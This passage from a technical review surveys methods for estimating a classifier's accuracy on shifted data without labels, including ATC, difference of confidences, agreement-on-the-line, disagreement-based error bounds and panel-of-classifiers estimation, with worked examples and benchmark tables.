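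Volpi and colleagues tested the methods on 29 two-class datasets and 24 with more classes. From each they drew 1,000 test samples of 100 cases, with class frequencies chosen at random. This sampling produces pure label shift, so LEAP's assumption was true by design. O-LEAP had the lowest error on average and was most often best or statistically tied for best. Difference of Confidence was the next strongest method. O-LEAP usually kept improving as the samples grew, while Difference of Confidence often levelled off, although it was better than O-LEAP on one large dataset of poker hands.

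Moreo proves that a perfect method for calibrating a classifier, estimating class frequencies or estimating accuracy would also solve the other two problems. For example, a classifier that labels everyone sick has an accuracy equal to the share of people who are sick, so anyone who could estimate the accuracy of every classifier would also know the class frequencies.

### How certain are the estimates?

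An accuracy estimate is more useful with an interval that shows how far off it may be. Volpi and colleagues tried to produce such intervals by bootstrapping: they drew new samples at random from the target cases, repeated the estimate on each, and measured how much it varied. O-LEAP's intervals were narrower than those of Difference of Confidence but contained the true accuracy less often, and coverage was rather low for both.

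The example with the sick and healthy people suggests one reason the bootstrap interval is much too narrow. With 500 new cases, the share that the classifier flags varies by about 2.2 percentage points from sample to sample, but this moves the accuracy estimate by only about 0.3 points. The actual accuracy varies by about 1.6 points, because the number of those 500 people the classifier gets right also depends on chance. Bootstrapping the estimate misses most of that variation.

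Two papers address uncertainty under label shift. *From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) derives provably tighter confidence regions for the class weights. *Uncertainty-aware classifier accuracy prediction under prior probability shift* (Volpi, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2026) proposes three methods that return an interval along with the accuracy estimate. Two build on existing estimators of class frequencies, and the third is Bayesian. All three were competitive with strong alternatives, and one often gave the best balance between an accurate estimate and a good interval.

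These intervals still depend on the assumption of label shift, which was false for the thyroid networks of Sadib and colleagues. For the 614 images in the second collection, chance variation would justify an interval of about three points either side of the 83% estimate, but the true accuracy was 16 points below that estimate.

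## Estimating accuracy from a confidence threshold

PAPE and LEAP each assume a particular kind of shift. Most methods for image and text classifiers estimate accuracy from the model's confidence on the new inputs, without an explicit assumption about the shift.

### Average confidence and difference of confidences

The simplest estimate of accuracy is the model's average confidence. This estimate is too high when the model is overconfident, and shift usually increases the error because accuracy falls faster than confidence. Suppose a classifier has 80% accuracy and 86% average confidence on the source, but 60% accuracy and 78% average confidence on the target. The estimate is 6 points too high on the source and 18 points too high on the target.

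Guillory, Shankar and colleagues proposed a correction in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (2021). Their difference of confidences, or DoC, subtracts the fall in confidence from the known source accuracy:

estimated target accuracy = source accuracy − (source average confidence − target average confidence)

In the example this gives 80 − (86 − 78) = 72%, which is still 12 points too high. The correction removes the 8 points of overconfidence that the model already had on the source data, but not the 12 that the shift added.

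Temperature scaling removes most of the source overconfidence, so average confidence and DoC nearly agree on a calibrated model. On natural shifts from ImageNet, Garg and colleagues measured an average estimation error of 18.1 points for average confidence before temperature scaling and 6.0 after. The errors for DoC were 8.1 and 5.8.

Guillory's team also fitted a line that predicts the loss of accuracy from the loss of confidence. In the example, accuracy fell by 20 points and confidence by 8, a loss of 2.5 points of accuracy for each point of confidence. They fitted the line on synthetic shifts and used it on natural ones, where it cut the prediction error by 46%. In the same test, lines fitted to dataset distances such as the Fréchet distance predicted accuracy on natural shifts less well than plain average confidence.

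### How ATC sets its threshold

Average Thresholded Confidence, or ATC, counts examples instead of averaging their confidences. Garg and colleagues give each example a score s(x) that is higher when the model is surer, and choose the threshold t on labeled source data so that

share of source examples with s(x) < t = error rate on the source

The estimated error on the target is then the share of target examples with s(x) < t. For example, if the classifier is 80% accurate on 1,000 validation examples, it makes 200 errors, so the threshold is set just above the 200th-lowest score. If 35% of the target examples score below that threshold, the estimated error is 35% and the estimated accuracy is 65%.

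The 200 lowest-scoring examples need not be the 200 errors. Perhaps 120 of them are wrong and 80 are right, in which case another 80 errors lie above the threshold. The two groups of 80 cancel out on the source, but they may not on the target:

estimated accuracy − true accuracy = share wrong above t − share right below t

Suppose the target has 1,000 examples. The classifier gets 100 of the 350 below the threshold right and 180 of the 650 above it wrong. The true accuracy is then 57%, so the estimate of 65% is 8 points too high.

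ATC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can work with a badly calibrated model. If a model's confidences were all too high but kept the same order, the threshold would move up and the estimate would stay the same. ATC is accurate only if errors above the threshold and correct answers below it stay equally common, which nobody can check without target labels. The same paper's identifiability result implies that ATC must fail for some shifts.

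Garg and colleagues tried two scores, confidence and the negative entropy of the class probabilities. A prediction of 60%, 40% and 0% has the same confidence as one of 60%, 20% and 20%, but the second has higher entropy (0.95 against 0.67), so its negative entropy score is lower. With two classes, both scores rank the examples in the same order and temperature scaling doesn't change that order, so every version of ATC gives the same estimate. With more classes, the choice of score and temperature scaling can both change the estimate.

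### Tests on images and text

In the main experiments, Garg and colleagues kept each trained network fixed, changed the target data, and used target labels only to calculate the true accuracy. For ImageNet, the natural shifts were three versions of ImageNetV2 and a set of sketches, and the synthetic shifts were 95 corrupted test sets. They also used BREEDS, a benchmark that groups ImageNet classes into broader ones and can put different subpopulations in training and testing. A network might learn "bird" from some species and then be tested on others.

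The table shows average estimation errors in percentage points after temperature scaling. Importance weighting here uses weights for ranges of the model's confidence. Entity-30 and Nonliving-26 are two of the BREEDS datasets, and models were tested on unseen subpopulations of each.

| Shift | Average confidence | DoC | Importance weighting | ATC, confidence | ATC, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
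| ImageNet, natural | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.50 | 2.17 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, synthetic | 8.51 | 7.90 | 10.12 | 2.53 | 4.89 |
| CIFAR-10, synthetic | 11.91 | 11.08 | 10.20 | 4.25 | 3.87 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.38 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Entity-30 | 26.27 | 25.42 | 26.85 | 14.30 | 10.57 |
| Nonliving-26 | 29.87 | 29.31 | 31.53 | 20.12 | 18.26 |

ATC had the lowest error in every row, and an error of 0.80 points is small enough for almost any decision. The entropy version was usually the better of the two, but not on corrupted ImageNet images. Temperature scaling raised its error there from 2.61 to 4.89 points, and also raised it with a second network, a ResNet-50. A user without target labels can't tell in advance whether scaling will help.

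The errors on unseen subpopulations are too large for most uses. If ATC estimates 75% and is off by 18 points, the true accuracy could be 57%. On Nonliving-26, the new subpopulations account for only part of the error, which was already 10.26 points when the target contained the same subpopulations as the training data.

Fitting a line to DoC, as Guillory and colleagues had done, made it competitive with ATC on these datasets. Garg and colleagues fitted the line on labeled shifts with familiar subpopulations and tested it on shifts with unseen ones. On Entity-30, DoC's error fell from 24.7 to 12.3 points, compared with 10.2 for the confidence version of ATC. On Nonliving-26, it fell from 29.9 to 18.1, slightly better than ATC's 19.4. ATC has the advantage of needing no labeled examples of other shifts.

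ATC does not always beat simpler methods, and DoC estimated accuracy better in the census experiments of Białek and colleagues.

### A shift on which ATC is provably right

Garg and colleagues also analyzed a simple model in which ATC's estimate converges on the true accuracy. Each input has two features, a signal and a spurious feature. The signal is always positive in class A and negative in class B. The spurious feature is usually +1 in class A and −1 in class B, but sometimes the reverse, much as a photo of a cow usually but not always has a grassy background. The classifier relies on both features. In the simplest case, it adds them, predicts A if the sum is positive, and is more confident the further the sum is from zero.

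For example, suppose the signal in class A is spread evenly between 0.2 and 2.2, with class B as its mirror image. When the spurious feature matches the class, the sum is at least 1.2 from zero on the correct side, so the classifier is always right. When it doesn't match, the sums in class A run from −0.8 to 1.2, and the 40% that are negative are errors. ATC sets its threshold so that as many examples fall below it as there are errors. That threshold is 0.4 from zero, because 40% of the mismatched inputs have sums between −0.4 and 0.4 and no matched input has a sum in that range.

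When the share of mismatched inputs rises from 10% to 50%, errors rise from 4% of all inputs to 20%, and so does the share of inputs below the threshold. The estimate stays right because the shift changes the proportion of mismatched inputs but not what they look like. Average confidence and DoC fail on this shift because the classifier's probabilities are poorly calibrated.

The theorem also bounds the error from using a finite sample, and the bound depends on the number of mismatched source examples. If 1,000 of 10,000 source examples are mismatched, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points of the true accuracy with 95% probability.

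The guarantee no longer holds if the range of the signal changes. Suppose the clearest examples disappear, so that the signal in class A runs only from 0.2 to 1.2. The sums of mismatched inputs now run from −0.8 to 0.2. The classifier gets 80% of these inputs wrong, but only 60% of them fall below the confidence threshold. If half of all inputs are mismatched, ATC estimates an accuracy of 70%, while the true accuracy is 60%. A foggy lens might have a similar effect on photographs by making every object less distinct.

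### Scores that use the spread of predictions

A model that predicts the same class for almost every image can be very confident and mostly wrong. Average confidence misses this, and ATC can too, because both are computed from each prediction separately. Several later methods also use the distribution of predictions over the classes.

One of these is the nuclear norm. Put the class probabilities of n images into a matrix P with one row per image and one column for each of the k classes. The score is

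‖P‖* / √(min(n, k) × n)

where ‖P‖* is the sum of the matrix's singular values, which is larger when the rows point in different directions. Take four images and two classes. If the model is certain that two images are cats and two are dogs, the score is 1. If it is certain that all four are cats, the score is 0.71, although the average confidence is still 100%. If it gives both classes 50% every time, the score is 0.5.

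Confidence Optimal Transport (COT) assumes that the classes are as common in the target as in the source. It turns the predicted probabilities into definite labels in those proportions, moving as little probability between classes as possible, and uses the average probability moved per image as the estimated error. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the source, and the model gives "cat" a probability of 90% on three target images and 40% on a fourth. Labeling two of the three as cats moves 0.1 each, but the third has to be labeled a dog, which moves 0.9. Labeling the fourth a dog moves 0.4. The average is 1.5/4, so the estimated accuracy is 62.5%, whereas average confidence would give 82.5%. If the first three images really are all cats, the classes are not equally common in the target, and COT lowers its estimate because of a correct prediction.

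MaNo is another matrix score, but it measures only confidence. It raises every entry of the matrix to the fourth power, averages the results and takes the fourth root, so a few high probabilities count for more than many middling ones. When the predictions are close to uniform on average, it converts raw scores to probabilities using a gentler polynomial instead of the usual exponential function.

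In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared twelve such scores. The team includes the three researchers who proposed estimating accuracy from rotation prediction. For each of 16 combinations of a model and a family of shifts, they measured how well a straight line fit the relationship between each score and true accuracy. The average R² was 0.984 for the nuclear norm, 0.971 for COT, 0.891 for ATC, 0.882 for MaNo and 0.865 for DoC.

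ATC's lower average comes largely from a few bad cases. For ConvNeXt on ImageNet-C, its R² was 0.409, compared with 0.967 for the nuclear norm. On corruptions that account for scene depth, ATC averaged slightly higher, at 0.985 against 0.975. MaNo had no advantage over ATC in this comparison.

These figures measure how well a score tracks accuracy, not how many points an estimate is off. ATC gives an accuracy percentage directly, but a nuclear norm of 0.7 does not mean 70% accuracy. To convert the norm to an accuracy, a user has to fit a line on labeled test sets, as with rotation accuracy.

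Scores based on spread also work less well under label shift. When Deng and colleagues made some ImageNet-C classes much rarer than others, the nuclear norm and COT became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. Average confidence and DoC continued to track accuracy, which is a reason to prefer these simpler methods if an operator expects the mix of classes to change a lot.

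### ALSA: learning which outputs tend to be right

ATC applies one threshold to every class, although a model may be reliable at 80% confidence on one class and unreliable at 95% on another. *ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the model's logits, the raw class scores before conversion to probabilities, to learn how likely a prediction is to be correct.

ALSA places a set of anchors among the logits of labeled source examples. Each anchor has a position a, a peak value p and a number v that controls how quickly its influence fades. Its influence on a logit vector z is

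p × exp(−v² × dist(z, a)²)

The model tends to be right near an anchor with a positive p and wrong near one with a negative p. The program adds up the anchors' influences on each example and converts the sum to a probability that the model is right. It adjusts all the anchors until these probabilities fit the source data. The estimated accuracy is the average probability over the target data. A target example far from every anchor gets the probability of a random guess, which is 1/k for k classes.

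ALSA compares logits by cosine distance, which depends only on their direction. It therefore treats logits of (1, 0) and (10, 0) alike, although the corresponding confidences are 73% and 99.995%. Liu's team argue that probabilities discard useful information about the size of the logits, but cosine distance discards it too, so any benefit must come from learning different regions separately.

These are the average errors in percentage points, using the Gaussian-shaped influence above:

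| Shift | DoC | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 2.68 | 0.75 | 9.57 | 3.22 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 6.44 | 2.28 | 3.18 | 4.18 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 7.80 | 3.85 | 2.41 | 6.56 |
| Amazon reviews, new reviewers | 2.65 | 5.82 | 4.18 | 1.17 |
| Digits on photographic backgrounds | 13.44 | 13.63 | 4.96 | 3.09 |
| Office-31, images from other sources | 34.47 | 41.55 | 11.40 | 7.77 |
| Citation network, later years | 3.67 | 25.31 | 12.09 | 1.30 |

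ALSA's main strength is that its average error never exceeded 8 points on any dataset, whereas every other method's exceeded 10 on at least one. ATC was clearly better on ImageNetV2 and the corrupted images. Its error of 0.75 points on ImageNetV2 is close to Garg's 0.80 on natural ImageNet shifts. The two papers' results differ on Amazon reviews, where ATC's error was 1.6 points in one and 5.8 in the other. Liu and colleagues used only three training runs, and ATC's error varied greatly between them.

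The CIFAR and digit networks were also trained on deliberately unbalanced data, with one digit 100 times as common as another. Such data should favor a method that can treat classes differently, so the digit result may not carry over to balanced data. ALSA also assumes that the same logits imply the same label probabilities on the source and the target. This assumption fails under very heavy corruption, and ALSA then tends to overestimate accuracy.

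### STAMP: ranking models without target data

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, try to predict how well models will cope with a shift before any target data exist. Their score compares the model's outputs on two kinds of source image pairs:

STAMP = 1 − (average squared distance for related pairs) / (average squared distance for random pairs)

A related pair is two chest X-rays of the same patient from different visits, or two ImageNet images of the same class. A ResNet-18 trained on X-rays had average squared distances of 0.0050 for related pairs and 0.0224 for random ones, which gives a score of 0.78. A high score means the outputs depend more on the patient or the object than on incidental differences between images.

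STAMP ranks models rather than estimating their accuracy. Mahbub and Biswas tested it on 44 X-ray models and four outside collections, measuring the rank correlation between the models' scores and their AUCs (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). STAMP averaged 0.715. ATC, which used unlabeled target images, reached only 0.380, but it was designed to estimate accuracy, not AUC.

The models' AUC on labeled source images is a more useful comparison, and it gave 0.727. A developer who has trained a classifier normally has such labels, so STAMP would not have been a better guide by itself. It does seem to add information, since its correlation with target AUC on a Vietnamese collection was still 0.545 after adjusting for source AUC. Among 27 ImageNet models, its rank correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.905 to 0.984 over five shifts. On one of these shifts, photographs from households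 with different incomes, STAMP reached 0.940, compared with 0.902 for ordinary ImageNet accuracy.

The paper's approximate bound on target error is too loose to turn the score into an accuracy:

target error ≈ 4 × (1 − STAMP) / STAMP + a term that grows with the shift

The first term is above 100% for any model that scores below 0.8, as 41 of the 44 X-ray models do. For the best model, which scores 0.805, the term is 97% before adding anything for the shift.

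STAMP uses no target data, so it also gives a model the same score whichever hospital will use it. One ResNet-50 variant scored well because its outputs were unusually steady across repeated X-rays of the same source patients, but its rank on the Vietnamese collection differed from its STAMP rank by 21 places.

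## Estimating accuracy from how often two networks agree

ATC and related methods estimate accuracy from the probabilities of a single network. Another approach is to train the same network twice and measure how often the two copies disagree, since they won't make exactly the same mistakes. This requires no labels, and on data like the training data, the disagreement rate is close to the networks' error rate.

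Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, trained pairs of networks on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and changed only the random starting weights. The networks had an average error rate of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of the test images. When the two networks in each pair had different training images, the error rate was 34.1% and the disagreement rate was 35.4%. The two rates could have been much further apart, because two networks that each get 34% of images wrong could disagree on no images if their mistakes are identical, or on 68% if they never get the same image wrong.

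### Why disagreement can equal error

Jiang and colleagues' explanation relies on the calibration of a large group of networks instead of a single one. With a very large number of trained copies, some images get the label "cat" from 80% of the copies and "dog" from 20%. If the group is calibrated, 80% of these images are cats and the rest are dogs. Two copies picked at random disagree on such an image with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. One copy picked at random is wrong on 20% of the cats and 80% of the dogs, so its error rate on these images is also 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%. If a share q of the copies choose "cat", both rates are 2q(1 − q). This holds for every q, so the two rates are equal over the whole dataset.

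The second copy can stand in for the true label because the votes and the labels have the same distribution. This fails when the copies' votes are no longer calibrated. If, after a shift, only 60% of the images with an 80% vote for "cat" are cats, the copies still disagree on 32% of these images, but their error rate is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 80% = 44%.

Shared mistakes can cause the same failure. Suppose two networks each get 10 of 100 source photographs wrong, and on five of these they give the same wrong answer. Each is wrong alone on five others, so they disagree on 10 photographs. This equals the number each gets wrong, so the estimate is exact. Now suppose that 100 target photographs include 20 cows on beaches, which both networks call camels, and that their other mistakes follow the same pattern as before. Each network gets 30 wrong, 25 of them in common, but they still disagree on only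 10. The estimated accuracy is therefore 90%, while the true accuracy is 70%.

With two classes, the disagreement rate equals the error rate only if the two networks share half of their mistakes. Some other label-free methods assume instead that the networks' errors are independent. In that case, two networks that are each wrong on 10% of inputs would both be wrong on 1% and disagree on 18%.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between average disagreement and average error is at most the ensemble's calibration error, summed over all classes. For the networks with different starting weights, the gap was 3.0 points and the bound was 9.8. They acknowledge that checking calibration on new data takes labels, which the method is meant to do without. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, call the argument circular for this reason. They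 trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet pictures of the same ten classes. Calibration got worse under this shift and as the networks disagreed more, which weakens the bound in the cases where a user most needs it.

The empirical pattern holds more reliably than the theory. Jiang and colleagues also trained networks on one of four styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. For networks pretrained on ImageNet, disagreement roughly equaled error for all but three of the combinations, such as training on photographs and testing on sketches. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that the networks' combined predictions were poorly calibrated on ImageNet-R and on RxRx1, a collection of microscope images of cells. Agreement still ranked models by accuracy very well, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979, but a ranking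 does not give a model's accuracy in percent.

### Agreement-on-the-line

In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek and colleagues found a way to use agreement that does not require it to equal accuracy. On many shifts, models' source and target accuracies lie on a line after the probit transformation Φ⁻¹. Baek's team found that the agreement of pairs of neural networks then also lies on a line, with nearly the same slope a and intercept b:

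Φ⁻¹(target agreement) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(source agreement) + b

Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

The networks can have different designs. Anyone with several networks can fit the upper line using unlabeled target data, then apply it to a model's source accuracy to estimate its target accuracy.

For ImageNetV2, the agreement of 50 networks gave a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. Take a model that is 76% accurate on ImageNet:

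1. Φ⁻¹(0.76) is 0.706.
2. The line gives 0.972 × 0.706 − 0.274 = 0.412.
3. Φ(0.412) is 0.66, so the estimated accuracy on ImageNetV2 is 66%.

The true accuracy line has a slope of 0.946 and an intercept of −0.309, which gives 64%. The estimate is two points too high, but it captures most of the 12-point drop.

A refined version, ALine-D, also uses how often the particular model agrees with others on the target. For each pair of models,

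average of Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × (average of Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement))

Suppose two models, both 76% accurate on ImageNet, agree on 80% of its images. The line predicts they will agree on 70.7% of ImageNetV2. If they agree on 72% instead, the accuracy estimate for the pair rises from 66.0% to 67.4%. Three models form three pairs, and each pair gives one equation, which is just enough to solve for three accuracies. With more models, the program finds the accuracies that best fit all the equations.

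The table shows average estimation errors in percentage points. CIFAR-10.2 is another re-collected version of CIFAR-10. The ATC figures use whichever setting worked better, with or without temperature scaling, which favors ATC.

| Shift | Disagreement as error | ATC, entropy | ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 5.98 | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 5.42 | 4.35 | 3.93 |
| ImageNetV2 | 6.70 | 1.14 | 2.06 |
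| CIFAR-10-C, fog | 3.47 | 1.78 | 1.45 |
| CIFAR-10-C, snow | 2.57 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| Satellite images, later years | 8.99 | 1.53 | 1.30 |
| RxRx1 | 8.69 | 2.97 | 0.27 |
| Wildlife cameras, new locations | 7.35 | 12.12 | 4.95 |
| Tissue slides, new hospital | 6.79 | 11.93 | 5.47 |

ALine-D is only slightly more accurate than ATC on most of these shifts. Baek and colleagues report that ATC was much less accurate for weak models than for strong ones, while ALine-D did about equally well for both.

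In the last two rows, neither accuracy nor agreement has a strong linear relation (R² of 0.42 for the cameras and 0.23 for the slides). This is the method's main attraction, because a user can plot the agreement of the available networks, see that the points do not form a line, and distrust the estimate. ATC has no such check. On the wildlife cameras, plain average confidence was slightly better than ALine-D, with an error of 4.46 points.

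The accuracy estimate can be wrong even when the agreement line fits well. On CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line fits almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), but its slope is 0.839, while the accuracy line's slope is 0.768. ALine-D's estimate was off by almost four points there, and nothing in the unlabeled data revealed the mismatch. A concept shift could lower accuracy much further without changing the agreement line.

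The matching slopes also seem to occur only with neural networks. On foggy images, random forests and nearest-neighbor classifiers lie on the same accuracy line as neural networks, but their agreement follows a different line. Baek and colleagues have no explanation for this. The method requires only modest computation because the networks don't have to be trained separately. Using saved versions of a single network from different points in its training, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 on ImageNetV2.

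### Fine-tuned models can agree too much

Most developers now start from a large pretrained model, called a foundation model, and train it briefly on their own task. Copies made this way start from the same pretrained weights and may make the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compares three ways of making the copies differ: giving the final layer different random starting weights, changing the order of the training data, and training each copy on a different random tenth of the data.

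Only random final layers reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With reordered data or data subsets, the copies agreed almost as often on the target as on the source, so the agreement line implied that accuracy would hardly fall. For CLIP with a newly trained final layer, ALine-D's estimates on CIFAR-10-C were off by 14.6% of the true accuracy with random final layers, 37.0% with reordered data and 35.9% with data subsets. Even the 14.6% error is large, about nine points at a true accuracy of 60%. Errors were lower for small language models that answer questions about a text. When the texts changed from Wikipedia articles to Reddit posts, the errors were 3.5%, 9.6% and 13.9%, in the same order.

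Combining different foundation models also adds variety. This worked for language tasks, but image models pretrained on different datasets can differ in effective robustness, and then no single line fits them all.

### An upper bound from a hostile critic

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, look for an upper limit on a classifier's error, because an estimate that is right on average can still be badly wrong on the next dataset. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on source data and disagree with it on as much of the target data as possible.

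The critic represents a pessimistic guess about the true labels. If a simple rule can fit the source and still contradict the classifier on half of the target, that rule might be the truth, and the classifier might be wrong on half of the target. If even a determined search finds no such rule, a large error is less plausible. With n source and m target examples, the bound is

target error ≤ source error + (critic's disagreement on target − critic's disagreement on source) + √((n + 4m) ln(1/δ) / (2nm))

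The last term allows for sampling error, and δ is the accepted probability that sampling error makes the bound fail. Suppose the classifier has a 10% error on the source data, and the critic disagrees with it on 4% of the source and 35% of the target. With 5,000 examples of each and δ = 1%, the last term is 4.8 points. The target error is then at most 10 + (35 − 4) + 4.8 = 45.8%, so the target accuracy is at least 54%.

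The proof depends on one assumption, that the critic's disagreement with the classifier rises from source to target at least as much as the true labels' disagreement with it. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that this is reasonable because the critic, unlike the true labels, is chosen to make that particular classifier look bad. The critic has to be flexible enough to find cases where the classifier could do badly, but a more flexible critic gives a looser bound. Their critic is a linear classifier that uses either the network's internal features or only its final class scores.

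They tested the bound on 11 image datasets. With internal features, it held every time but was on average 28 points away from the true accuracy. With class scores, it held in 98.9% of cases and was off by 15 points on average. ATC's average error was under 7 points, but it overestimated accuracy in 71% of cases, by about 8 points on average. A hospital that must not use a classifier below 70% accuracy might prefer the bound to ATC, though it would then also reject many classifiers that are good enough.

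The bound is less reliable for networks with domain-adversarial training, which trains a network to use features that make source and target data hard to tell apart. The critic has to distinguish the two in order to agree with the classifier on source data and disagree on target data, so this training weakens the critic without making the classifier correct. When computed from class scores, the bound held for only 75% of these networks. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this weakness from their assumption, which is an advantage over methods whose failures are unexpected.

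*ODD* (Mishra and Liu, 2025) tightens the bound by changing how the critic is trained. Some target images look just like source images, and the original training pushes the critic to both agree and disagree with the classifier on them. ODD trains a second classifier to tell source from target, and weights each target image by the estimated probability that it came from the target. Disagreement on images that could have come from the source then counts for little in the critic's training. The method also assumes that, where the two datasets overlap, the original classifier makes no more errors on the target than on the source.

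Mishra and Liu's comparison, which leaves out the domain-adversarial networks here, shows what the change costs:

| Method | Did not overestimate accuracy | Average distance from true accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ATC, entropy | 28.6% | 6.6 points |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, features | 100% | 28.4 points |
| Rosenfeld and Garg, class scores | 98.9% | 15.3 points |
| ODD, features | 98.9% | 25.4 points |
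| ODD, class scores | 93.4% | 11.9 points |

With class scores, ODD tightens the bound by 3.4 points but raises the failure rate from about 1% to almost 7%, although δ was 1% for both. When ODD's bound failed, it overestimated accuracy by only 2.9 points on average. Mishra and Liu suspect that ODD sometimes overstates the overlap. They also point out that if source and target follow different labeling rules, both bounds need an extra term that nobody can calculate without target labels, so neither covers concept shift.

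### Comparing a classifier with a foundation model

Copies of one network share mistakes because they learned from the same data. A model trained on other data should share fewer. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, use CLIP or a similar model, SigLIP, as the second opinion. Their method, FRAP, does not trust it fully, since a specialized classifier may know its own subject better:

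1. Rescale CLIP's probabilities with a temperature that brings them as close as possible to the classifier's on the unlabeled target images.
2. For each image, average the two sets of probabilities, with more weight on the more confident model.
3. Multiply the classifier's probability for each class by the averaged one and add up the products.
4. Set a threshold on this score with labeled source data, as in ATC, and count the target images below it as errors.

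Suppose the classifier gives "cat" 80% and "dog" 20%. If CLIP gives "cat" 60%, the score is 0.63. If CLIP gives "dog" 60%, the score falls to 0.58, which may put the image below the threshold.

Over 18 combinations of datasets and shifts, FRAP with CLIP had an average error of 6.53 points. The next best method, a version of COT with a threshold, had an average error of 6.72 points. The average was about 8.5 for ATC and 14.87 for plain disagreement between two networks. FRAP's error was 2.1 points on natural shifts of CIFAR-10, compared with 7.0 for the best earlier method, but 12.4 points on handwritten digits, compared with 2.0 for DoC.

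CLIP's knowledge seems to account for only part of this result. When the team replaced CLIP with random probabilities, the average error rose only to 8.10 points, slightly lower than ATC's. Treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave an error of 10.32 points. Rescaling CLIP's probabilities helps, since the average error without it was 8.20 points. But fitting the temperature to the target images has no clear advantage over a well-chosen fixed temperature. A fixed value of 0.01 gave almost the same error with CLIP (6.61 points), and a fixed temperature gave a lower error with SigLIP (5.65 points against 7.32).

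### Checking a language model against itself

A language model can give a second answer itself if the question has parts. Asked "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?", it can answer directly, or first name the president at the time and then his wife. Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026), in *Operadic consistency*, score how well the direct answer matches the answer reached in steps. The name comes from operads, a branch of algebra that describes how operations fit inside one another. The check takes three calls to the model.

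They tested 12 models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on four sets of 403 to 625 questions. Human annotators had already split each question into two steps. Models with more consistent answers were also more accurate, with correlations between 0.86 and 0.94. To estimate accuracy from consistency, they fitted a line to 11 models and applied it to the twelfth. The average error was 3.0 points and ranged from 2.1 to 4.7 across the question sets.

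The usual alternative is to ask the model the same question ten times and measure how often the answers match. This method's average error was 4.6 points, and on two of the four sets it did not correlate significantly with accuracy. A model that assigns high probability to a false answer will repeat it ten times, but may contradict it when working through the steps.

The 3-point figure has limited practical use because fitting the line requires the other 11 models' accuracies on the same questions, and anyone with the answers could grade the twelfth model directly. For unlabeled questions, the line would have to be fitted on a different set, and this experiment does not test whether it would still hold. The check also misses errors that occur in both routes, such as a wrong belief about who was president.

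For models that reason at length before answering, Bottman and colleagues took the steps from the model's own reasoning, so they needed no annotator. With five such models and three calls per question, consistency between the two routes predicted correct answers less well than repeated sampling did, but using both methods worked better than using either alone.

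## Estimating accuracy from a panel with independent errors

An approach older than agreement-on-the-line estimates accuracy from the observers' answers alone, without the labeled source data that agreement-on-the-line needs to turn agreement between networks into accuracy. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates from patient records for which nobody knew the true answer. Corrada-Emmanuel (2024), in *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems*, traces the idea of a jury grading itself back to them.

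This approach uses no source data, so it needs no assumption about how the target differs from the source. It instead assumes that the classifiers' errors are independent, meaning that for inputs with the same true label, knowing that one classifier is wrong does not change the probability that another is wrong.

### Three classifiers and their agreement rates

Suppose three classifiers sort the same inputs into two classes, and classifier i is right with probability p_i on either class. Two classifiers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent, their agreement rate is

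a_ij = p_i p_j + (1 − p_i)(1 − p_j)

Doubling this and subtracting 1 gives

2a_ij − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

A pair of classifiers gives one equation with two unknowns, which is not enough. Three classifiers form three pairs, so there are as many equations as unknowns. Multiplying the equations for the two pairs that include classifier 1 and dividing by the third leaves

(2p₁ − 1)² = (2a₁₂ − 1)(2a₁₃ − 1) / (2a₂₃ − 1)

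Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64, so 2p₁ − 1 is either 0.8 or −0.8. The positive root gives accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The negative root gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which fit equally well because replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the agreement rates unchanged.

Users normally rule out the mirror solution by assuming that the classifiers beat chance. This assumption would be wrong under an extreme concept shift. If the labels "cat" and "dog" were swapped, the votes would stay the same, but the mirror solution would be the true one.

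### Shared mistakes make the estimates too high

Suppose the true accuracies are still 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, but the classifiers share some mistakes. With independent errors, classifiers 1 and 2 would both be wrong on 2% of inputs, 1 and 3 on 3%, and 2 and 3 on 6%. If these shares are instead 5%, 7% and 11%, the agreement rates rise to 0.80, 0.74 and 0.72. The formula then gives accuracies of about 0.90, 0.87 and 0.80, which overstates the weakest classifier's accuracy by about ten points.

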